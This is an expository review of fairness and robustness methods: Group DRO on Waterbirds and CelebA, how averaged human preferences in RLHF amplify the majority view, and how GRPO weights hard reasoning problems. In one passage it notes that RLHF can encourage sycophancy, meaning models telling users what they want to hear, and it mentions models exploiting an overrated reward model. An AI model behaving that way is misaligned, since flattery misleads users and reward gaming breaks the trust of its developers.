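Comparisons like this need caution because the same method can get very different scores on the same benchmark. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from an earlier benchmark study, while *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists it at 90.6%.

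| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, after tuning | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 89.9% |

Group DRO's advantage over average-loss training ranges from under two points to 28. Most of this spread comes from variation in the average-loss results, which were best when Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A new method's two-point lead over an older one on Waterbirds may therefore come from tuning. The larger gains on CelebA are harder to attribute to tuning, although Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy there using average-loss training with carefully selected settings.

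### Choosing a model still takes group labels

Group labels matter for choosing a method's settings, which weakens the claim that some methods work without them. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when developers could use group labels to choose its settings, but 40.6% when they could not, which is worse than average-loss training in the same table. (The table gives both versions the same average accuracy, 88.0%, which may be a copying error.) Idrissi and colleagues found the same problem with every method they tested. When they chose settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 10 points for subsampling, 15 for Group DRO and 20 for Just Train Twice.

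Tables of results can hide this dependence. Jo and colleagues' table lists Just Train Twice as using no group labels, but the method's CelebA score in that table, 81.5%, is close to what other researchers obtained with labelled validation data.

The main reply to this objection is that labelling a validation set still takes much less work than labelling all the training data. But the set must contain enough rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues set aside about 1,200 Waterbirds images for validation. They were pasting in the backgrounds themselves, so they could give each type of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. If the set had been as skewed as the training data, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would have changed the group's accuracy by seven points. They acknowledge that choosing settings would be noisier in an ordinary application.

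Newer work tends to make better use of the labelled validation data instead of doing without it. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often choose a network before refitting its last layer, although a network that performs poorly at that stage may have the best features. They save several versions during training, refit the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and then choose among them. Combined with a new way of dividing the training data, this raised average worst-group accuracy to 87.0%, from 83.9% for methods with the same access to group labels.

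Privacy protection can also make it harder to improve accuracy for the worst-served group. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, usually by capping each example's contribution to a training step and adding random noise. Worst-group training makes examples from a badly served group contribute more, and the cap can cancel this. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, instead draw more examples from the group with the higher loss and adjust the cap to keep the privacy guarantee. In their experiments, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering the average. The guarantee covers a person's features and label but not the person's group, which may be the most sensitive fact.

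### Hard images and wrong labels

An image can have a high loss because it is hard or because its label is wrong, and a method that gives more weight to high losses cannot distinguish the two cases. Label errors do the most damage in small groups. Suppose the Waterbirds images were photographs taken in the wild, with the same true group sizes, and 2% of the bird labels were wrong at random. About 70 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", alongside about 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. More than half of the smallest group would be mislabelled, and Group DRO would give those images the most weight.

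Just Train Twice would have a milder version of the problem. If the first model classified birds by background, its predictions would differ from the recorded labels on about 326 images. About 235 of these would be correctly labelled birds on the unusual background, and 91 (28%) would be mislabelled birds on the usual background. The second model would train on many copies of both.

According to Jo and colleagues, the Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. These errors were not concentrated in the smallest group, because the backgrounds were chosen to match the recorded label even when it was wrong. Correcting them still raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. Many researchers, including Hill and colleagues, continue to use the uncorrected labels so that their results remain comparable. A score of 92% or 93% on those labels may be close to the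 best a network could get by using the bird rather than the background.

High losses can still help identify wrong labels. In the example with 2% wrong labels, an expert could check the 326 suspicious images much faster than all 4,795, then correct the mistakes before the second round of training. Giving more weight to high-loss cases is riskier when no expert can determine the right label.

### When the rare group itself changes

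Worst-group training prepares a model for changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the cases within a group will keep looking the same, and 56 photographs are weak evidence for that. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption on CelebA by training only on blond men without glasses and testing only on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. The three other methods they tested this way, all using group labels, scored between 50.3% and 60.6%.

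As a second precaution, their remedy looks for the small change to the network's internal features that would most raise the loss on each training example, and trains on the altered version. The permitted change is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, so it is larger for small groups, whose samples are less likely to be representative. Accuracy on blond men with glasses rose substantially, to 72.1%, but was still 18 points below the method's worst-group accuracy on the original data.

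In a similar test on Waterbirds, the rare training group contained only waterfowl, such as ducks, and the rare test group only seabirds. Group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly better than on the original data, because wrong labels had lowered the original score. With correct labels, the original score was 94.1%, so the change of species lowered accuracy by only about two points. The two tests suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on what changes within the group. A hospital that retrains a model to do better on a rare type of patient should therefore not assume that the improvement will carry over to patients of that type elsewhere.

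### Do larger models help minority groups?

Researchers have disagreed about whether making a network larger helps the groups on which it performs worst. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarises the two sides. Sagawa's group found that once a model was large enough to fit all its training data, further growth could increase errors on minority groups, because the model learned misleading correlations. In more extensive experiments with different network designs and starting points, Pham and colleagues found that larger models either helped the worst-performing group or did it no harm.

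Maity and colleagues then studied the question mathematically. In their model, a majority and a minority group have the same distribution of inputs, but the inputs relate to the outcome differently in each. The learner resembles a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays random while training fits only the second. As this network grows beyond the size of its training data, its error on the minority group falls. Discarding majority examples to balance the groups also lowers that error.

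This is weaker support for larger models than it appears. Maity and colleagues first analysed ordinary linear regression and found the opposite, that larger models made worse predictions for the minority when the data contained little noise. They set that analysis aside because it did not match the experiments with neural networks. That is a reasonable way to choose a theoretical model, but a theory chosen to agree with the experiments is not independent evidence for them. Their setting also differs from Waterbirds, where a gull is a waterbird on any background and the difficulty is that the background can mislead the classifier.

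Part of the disagreement may come from treating size as a single cause. In the Waterbirds table above, the network's size stays the same, but stopping it from memorising its training data hurt the worst group under average-loss training and helped it under Group DRO. Extra capacity could also help or harm depending on the objective and on how long training lasts. The newer comparisons do not resolve this disagreement, because Park and colleagues and Hill and colleagues still used ResNet-50 for their photographs in 2025.

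### Levelling down and users who leave

A developer can easily equalize accuracy across groups by making a model worse for the people it serves well. This is called *levelling down*, and whether a training method rewards it depends on the measure it uses.

| | Large group | Small group | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 80% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
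| Model 3 | 93% | 86% | 7 points | 86% |

A developer who minimises the gap picks model 2, which helps nobody, while one who maximises worst-group accuracy picks model 3. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues equate worst-group accuracy with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which ranks arrangements by how their worst-off members fare. Part of the correction to the Austrian job-seeker model had the same flaw as model 2, because it narrowed the gap between women and men largely by making more errors about men.

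But worst-group accuracy does not rule out levelling down, since it ranks models 1 and 2 as equal. If the small group's images were so blurred that no model could exceed 80% on them, Group DRO would keep shifting weight to that group, and nothing in its objective would keep the large group's accuracy above 80%. A developer can avoid this by using average accuracy to break ties between models with equal worst-group accuracy.

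More often, accuracy improves for the worst-off group and falls for the others. On Waterbirds, the adjustment for small groups raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.9. Among 10,000 birds with the same mix of groups as the training data, about 117 would be waterbirds on land. The adjustment would prevent at least seven errors on those birds, but total errors would rise from 340 to 630. Few people would accept this trade-off in a bird guide, though it might be worthwhile when detecting a rare disease that is deadly but treatable.

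The tradeoff can look different when a service retrains on its own users and the badly served ones leave, as in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues. In the earlier example, error rates of 5% and 10% left the two groups with 19,000 and 500 users, and the small group's share of users fell from 5% to 2.6%.

Levelling down to an error rate of 10% for everyone would restore the small group's share to 5%, but only by cutting the large group to 9,500 users while the small group stayed at 500. Lowering the small group's error rate to 6%, while raising the large group's to 6%, would also bring the share to 5%, but with about 830 users in the small group and 15,800 in the large one. The small group would then supply more examples for the next round. Group DRO also weakens the feedback, because its weights depend on each group's loss and not on how many users remain. It cannot replace the examples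 lost when people leave, so it works best if developers start using it before the group has shrunk.

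## Language models trained on averaged human preferences

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, unlike the pictures in the Waterbirds data, which each have one correct label. One person wants a short reply and another a full explanation, and on moral or political questions they may want opposite things. Yet developers usually train a language model on one score that pools many people's judgements. If most of those people prefer one kind of answer, training can make the model give that kind almost every time.

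### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. It gets its initial probabilities from a large body of text and examples of good answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then changes these probabilities in two steps.

In the first step, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a number. The Bradley–Terry formula links the numbers to the choices. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

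exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Suppose people chose A over B in 80% of comparisons. The formula gives 80% when exp(r(A) − r(B)) is 4, so the fitted gap between the rewards is ln 4, or about 1.39.

In the second step, developers train the language model to give answers with high rewards. They also penalise it for moving away from its starting point, because a model that chases the reward too hard will find answers that the reward model overrates. If π₀ stands for the probabilities before training and π for those afterwards, training maximises

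average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How 80% becomes near unanimity

Moving a little probability from B to A increases the expected reward in proportion to r(A) − r(B), but it also increases the penalty. The two effects balance when the odds of A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). In the example, this factor is 4^(1/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up 4 times as likely to give A as B when β is 1, and 4^10, or about a million, times as likely when β is 0.1.

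| Share of comparisons won by A | How often the model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and notes that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Within that range, the model can give the majority's preferred answer nearly every time, even when the majority is modest. If B has a reward of 0, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the average reward from 1.11 to 1.39, while B's share of the answers falls from one in five to about one in a million. If the model is meant to serve both sides, this is a proxy failure despite the higher reward.

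Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the amplification remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better data would not prevent it. The starting model's bias also matters. If that model gave A only 10% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise this to 31%, well short of 80%.

Training often stops before it reaches this optimum, so the table shows the result of fully optimizing the objective, which a given chatbot may not match. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models often assigned a probability above 99% to the dominant opinion on a question. That fits the theory, though other parts of training may have contributed.

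The penalty has this effect because it both keeps the model close to its starting point and is the only part of the objective that favours variety. Slocum and colleagues split it into two terms whose strengths can be set separately. When the variety term has a strength of 1, a model that starts evenly split between two answers and is trained on an 80% majority preference ends up favouring the majority's answer by 4 to 1, however weak the other term is. In their experiments, a setting between the usual one and full proportionality worked best, because too much variety lowered the quality of the answers.

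Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety alone, and apply it only to answers that resemble natural language. They measured how far each trained model was from the preferences in its reward model. The distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

### Simulated raters with conflicting tastes

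Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, studied how pooling preferences affects the reward model itself. They programmed 60 simulated raters, who made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, twenty detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and twenty technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their own group's preference about 80% to 85% of the time.

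The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons. They then sorted the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the answers they had preferred, and fitted a separate reward model to each cluster. The table shows how often the models predicted the choices of raters who were not in the training data.

| | One pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
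| Group 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 2 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 3 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The gap narrowed while all three groups gained. The improvement is more impressive because the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well.

The groups were the same size, so the experiment cannot support the paper's conclusion that majority preferences dominated. The paper nevertheless calls group 2 the majority and the others minorities. The experiment does show that one score may fit three conflicting tastes very badly. The pooled model was no more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time, so the alternative looks better than it would against a stronger model. Both kinds of reward model were logistic regressions, and the researchers did not train a language model on either of them.

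### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on majorities because it varies the sizes of the groups. It proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. It also derives a minimum for how far the resulting language model falls short of what a group wants. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

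Their remedy, max-min training, applies the worst-group objective from image classification to rewards. It maximises the lowest average reward of any group, with the usual penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that reward.

The algorithm needs a reward model for each group but does not require raters' group memberships in advance. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. In the experiments, this procedure sorted every simulated user correctly within four rounds.

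In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, whereas max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. A group's win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's taste, preferred the newly trained model's answer to the original model's.

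| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | Not given | Not given | 57.5% | 60.0% |

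A two-to-one difference in group size was enough to cause most of the loss in the smaller group's reward accuracy, as expected if the larger group decides every comparison on which the two disagree. When the groups were unequal, the smaller group's win rate was below 50%, so by GPT-4's judgement the training left these users worse off than before.

The win rates come from only 50 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. The max-min model also seems to have been trained on data from users split evenly between the two groups. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 1:1 row, where its advantage for the second group is eight points instead of fifteen. For two other pairs of tastes, the advantages were two and three points. It is still unclear how well the method works when one group supplies very little data.

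### When the worst-served group is also rare

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this and found that max-min training works less well when the worst-served group is also rare. In its version of the film review task, a group had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity. The objective gives the group priority, but it relies on a reward model fitted only to that group's comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the group, its reward model learns from 100 examples. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this model's error would be about ten times as large as that of a model fitted to all 10,000.

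Mukherjee and colleagues address this problem with a reward model that uses what the groups have in common. A shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, reduces each answer to a few traits, and each group has its own small set of weights on those traits. If both groups like correct answers, for instance, the model can learn to recognise them from the larger group's data, and it needs the rare group's data only to learn how much that group values them.

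They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment with some brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

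| Minority share of data | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: max-min | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

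The shared layer helped most when the minority was rare. On the mathematics problems, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because a few shared traits could not capture everything the group valued. Plain max-min training did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results varied a good deal between training runs.

The repair has limits that the paper understates. Its error bound depends on the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the group. Taken literally, the bound would hold even for a group that supplied no comparisons, although nothing would then determine that group's weights. In a third test, on dialogue, the majority had the lower average score. Although the method is meant to help the worst-off group, with a 1% minority the shared layer lowered the majority's score from −0.119 to −0.329 and raised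 the minority's from −0.038 to 0.017.

### Between the average and the minimum

*MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as unstable, and as compute-intensive because it uses extra reward models. The method also ignores every group except the one with the lowest reward at that moment.

There are many rules between the average and the minimum. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of them that combines several rewards r_i, with weights α_i that add up to one, as

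(Σ α_i r_i^p)^(1/p), where p is at most 1.

Setting p to 1 gives the average, and lowering it towards minus infinity approaches the minimum. Suppose one language model gives two groups rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.55 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first model has the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.525. With p = −1, the first model scores 0.45 and the second 0.52. The second model also has the higher minimum.

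*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a more recent method that adjusts the balance between groups during training. The method keeps a running record of each group's reward and gives more weight to groups whose rewards have been low. If two groups have running rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88, so the better-served group still has some influence. The method improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most tests it kept a higher overall score than taking the minimum.

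Srewa and colleagues used real opinion surveys, grouping respondents by country or US demographic group, which is an advance on using invented preferences. However, they treated a separate model's predictions of each group's answers as the truth. The language models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and they had to predict or rank answers to multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from helping people from those groups in conversation.

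### Disagreement that is partly error

All these methods assume that disagreement reflects different values, but some of it is error. If every rater prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time, the model should always give A, and matching the 80:20 split would make it wrong a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that raters disagreed on about 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used and that researchers attribute much of this to noise. Giving the majority's choice some extra weight then helps correct for errors, much as a majority vote does.

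Pooled data look the same whether a 20% minority vote comes from random error or real disagreement, but asking the same people twice can distinguish the two. Raters who make random errors 20% of the time will repeat their choice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If 80% of raters firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B, they will all repeat their choice. A single vote from each of a few people cannot separate the two explanations. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges this limit in its own data, where three people judged each post and one misreading could produce a two-to-one split.

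Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether people's responses reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot that depends on the wording. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that averaging had not cancelled out the errors.

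Raters may disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues would clarify the question before training separate models. Where an automatic check can establish the right answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly instead of relying on raters' preferences.

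This objection justifies cleaning the data, but not treating everyone who disagrees as mistaken. A group that consistently prefers B would pass the repeated-question test by giving the same answer each time, but ordinary pooled training would still nearly eliminate that answer.

### Who chooses the groups and the scale

Someone also has to decide which groups to consider. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model, but its users must first name a sensitive attribute such as age or education. Clustering doesn't require named groups, but someone must still choose the number of clusters and which features to compare. Splitting a group can reveal a poorly served subgroup, or create a group so small that its reward model mostly fits noise.

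Ordinary pooling also involves this decision, because it weights each group by its share of the comparisons. That share depends on whom the developer hired and may differ greatly from the group's share of users. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the raters' demographics and the way their disagreements are handled both affect how the trained model behaves.

Bradley–Terry comparisons determine only the differences between a group's rewards for different answers. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but it can change which group appears worst off. Suppose one group gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, and another gives A 0 and B 2. Max-min training would make the model give each answer half the time. If the second group's rewards were instead 5 and 7, the first group would always have the lower reward, and the model would always give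 A. Xiong and Singh address this by assuming that every group's rewards have the same average under some baseline model. This convention is reasonable, but it makes which group counts as worst-served depend partly on the baseline.

### One answer for opposed groups

In the GPT-2 test, one model could please both groups because a review could be both positive and short. Other preferences conflict. For example, a 47-word answer would be too long for Gopinadh and colleagues' concise group and too short for their detailed group.

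Suppose 80% of users want answer A, 20% want B, and nobody has any use for the other answer.

| Rule | Majority gets its preferred answer | Minority gets its preferred answer | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Match the proportions | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each user the answer they prefer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Max-min training treats the groups equally here by giving half of all users the wrong answer. Matching the proportions sometimes produces the minority's answer, but usually for a user in the majority. Both are poor substitutes for finding out what the user wants. For a question about public opinion, a single answer could instead describe both views.

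The last rule requires *conditioning on the user*, which means letting the answer depend on who is asking or on their stated preferences. Gopinadh and colleagues' separate reward models could support this if developers knew which one fitted each user. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea during training by comparing each answer's reward with the rewards of its own preference group, so adding a constant to one group's rewards should make no difference to training.

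Users can state their preferences for length or tone with little risk. Inferring preferences from age, nationality or past conversations is more intrusive and will misjudge people who differ from their group. Rare groups also remain a problem, because a model has little data from which to learn what they want.

A more serious danger is that the model tells people what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF already encourages this. It supports the criticism of training on a single average, but argues for minimum objective standards that would overrule many actual preferences. For example, a user who prefers a false medical claim would still get the true one. These standards protect users and third parties, but whoever sets them must again decide which minority views are legitimate differences and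 which are errors.

Most of these remedies are still research proposals. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied this kind of pluralistic training to widely available models.

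## Reasoning models and the problems they almost never solve

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct. Developers use these checks to train *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. During training, the model receives a *verifiable reward* when the check finds its answer correct. For a mathematics problem, the check usually compares the final answer with a stored one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

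This reward is usually closer to the target than a reward model's score, because it depends on whether the answer is right rather than whether people liked it. Training on it can still neglect the hardest problems, because the model can't learn from a problem until it produces some correct answers to it.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

The standard method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. For each problem, the model writes G answers, often 8 or 16, and the check gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

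A_i = (r_i − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how well the model would do on each problem, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 in the first case and 8 in the second, so a group with one success carries about two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this total is always 2G√(p̂(1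 − p̂)), where G is the number of answers in the group and p̂ is the share that are correct. The formula gives the same total for one success in eight as for seven.

If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right, but then the model has little left to learn from it.

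Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table shows this chance for groups of eight, along with the average total weight once the useless groups count as zero.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a useful group | Average total weight |
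|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 57% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.04 |

A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts gets about one eighteenth of the weight of a problem it solves half the time. Most of that difference comes from groups of attempts with no successes, and much less comes from the formula for groups with both successes and failures.

More attempts help if success is rare but possible. If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, about 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. At p = 0.1%, it takes about 690. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so p is seldom exactly zero, but a success rate of one in a billion is no more useful to a developer than zero.

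The model may even get worse on such problems. Like the preference training described earlier, GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that when every attempt at a problem fails, only this penalty still changes the model, and it can undo earlier progress on hard problems.

### How many problems stay at zero

To measure how often this happens, Agrawal, Liu and Huang counted the problems that earned no reward before GRPO and after one pass through the training data. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models from Alibaba. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school pupils, and DAPO-MATH, which is harder.

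| Model size (parameters) | Problem set | No reward before training | No reward after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

One pass is a short training run, and these shares depend on how many attempts each problem gets. In *Off-Context GRPO*, a paper from Meta, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each problem in the three hardest of MATH's five levels. It never solved 595 of the several thousand problems. The untrained model then solved 4.7% of those 595 when given 16 further attempts at each, so not all of them were impossible for it. Many problems that a model fails on every attempt in one small group probably have a low but positive chance of being solved. Others may have a wrong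 stored answer, so that a correct solution earns no reward and the problem looks hard, as the mislabelled images did.

Much of a model's training under GRPO can also come from problems it has nearly mastered. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gradient, the combined adjustment to the model's parameters, came from problems of each difficulty. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time accounted for 36.4% of the gradient, while those it solved less than half the time accounted for 9.0%.

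The pattern differed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. There the two shares were 9.6% and 32.4%. GRPO gives each nearly solved problem little weight, so the 36.4% on GSM8K probably reflects how many easy problems that set contains, and it shouldn't be treated as typical of GRPO.

### Giving hard problems more weight

The simplest response to useless groups is to drop them. The DAPO method discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws other problems to fill the batch. This saves computing time, but it is a kind of cream-skimming, because training then uses only problems that the model already solves some of the time.

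Other methods change the weights. Hernandez and colleagues replace GRPO's advantage with

A_i = G × exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ) − 1,

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the correct answers. On GSM8K they set τ to 0.1. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, test several rules, of which the simplest, Linear-R, is A_i = (r_i − p̂)/p̂. When every attempt fails, it sets each advantage to −1. The table shows the total weight, again ignoring signs, that each method gives to a group of eight.

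| Correct answers | GRPO | SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 0.1 | Linear-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both alternatives give a problem solved in one of eight attempts about seven times the weight of a problem solved in seven of eight. At this setting, they differ noticeably only on problems where every attempt fails.

SoftmaxGRPO cut the share of the gradient from nearly solved GSM8K problems from 36.4% to 10.0%. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.8% on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 58.1% on Countdown, and from 50.9% to 51.8% on DeepMath, a harder set. The GSM8K gain is small for a change that redirected about a quarter of the gradient, which suggests that much of GRPO's emphasis on easy problems did little to lower accuracy.

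Heckel and colleagues found a larger gain for models that started with almost no ability at the task. A base Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters began at about 2.5% on a version of Countdown and reached about 80% with Linear-R and 74% with GRPO. The two methods performed alike for the first 150 to 200 training steps and diverged only when mostly hard problems were left. In two other tests, the models already solved 30% to 40% of problems before this training because they had learned from worked solutions or other examples, and the choice of weights made no notable difference.

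Giving hard problems extra weight does not always work best. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with weights that favoured either hard or easy problems. Favouring hard problems gave the best results on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, while favouring easy ones did slightly better on MATH and on AMC23, an easier competition. The model trained with more weight on easy problems also learned faster at the start. They therefore recommend moving from easy problems to hard ones during training, which fits the late gain in Heckel and colleagues' Countdown test.

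None of these weights provides information about how to solve a problem that the model always fails. SoftmaxGRPO and Yu and colleagues' hard-first weights still give such a problem zero weight, and Linear-R can only make the failed answers less likely. In a simplified setting that treats each complete answer as a separate option, a formula from Yu and colleagues shows that Linear-R's update shifts probability to answers the model did not sample, and raises most those that were already likely. If p is one in a million, nearly all of that probability goes to other wrong answers. The update may still stop the model from repeating its most common mistake.

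*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) has a similar limitation. It compares each reward partly with past rewards on similar problems, so a group of answers that are all wrong gets negative advantages instead of zeros. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 51.7%, but that average does not show whether the model began to solve problems it had always failed. A group of eight correct answers likewise gets positive advantages, so the method also puts weight back on problems the model has already mastered.

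### Scoring the steps of failed attempts

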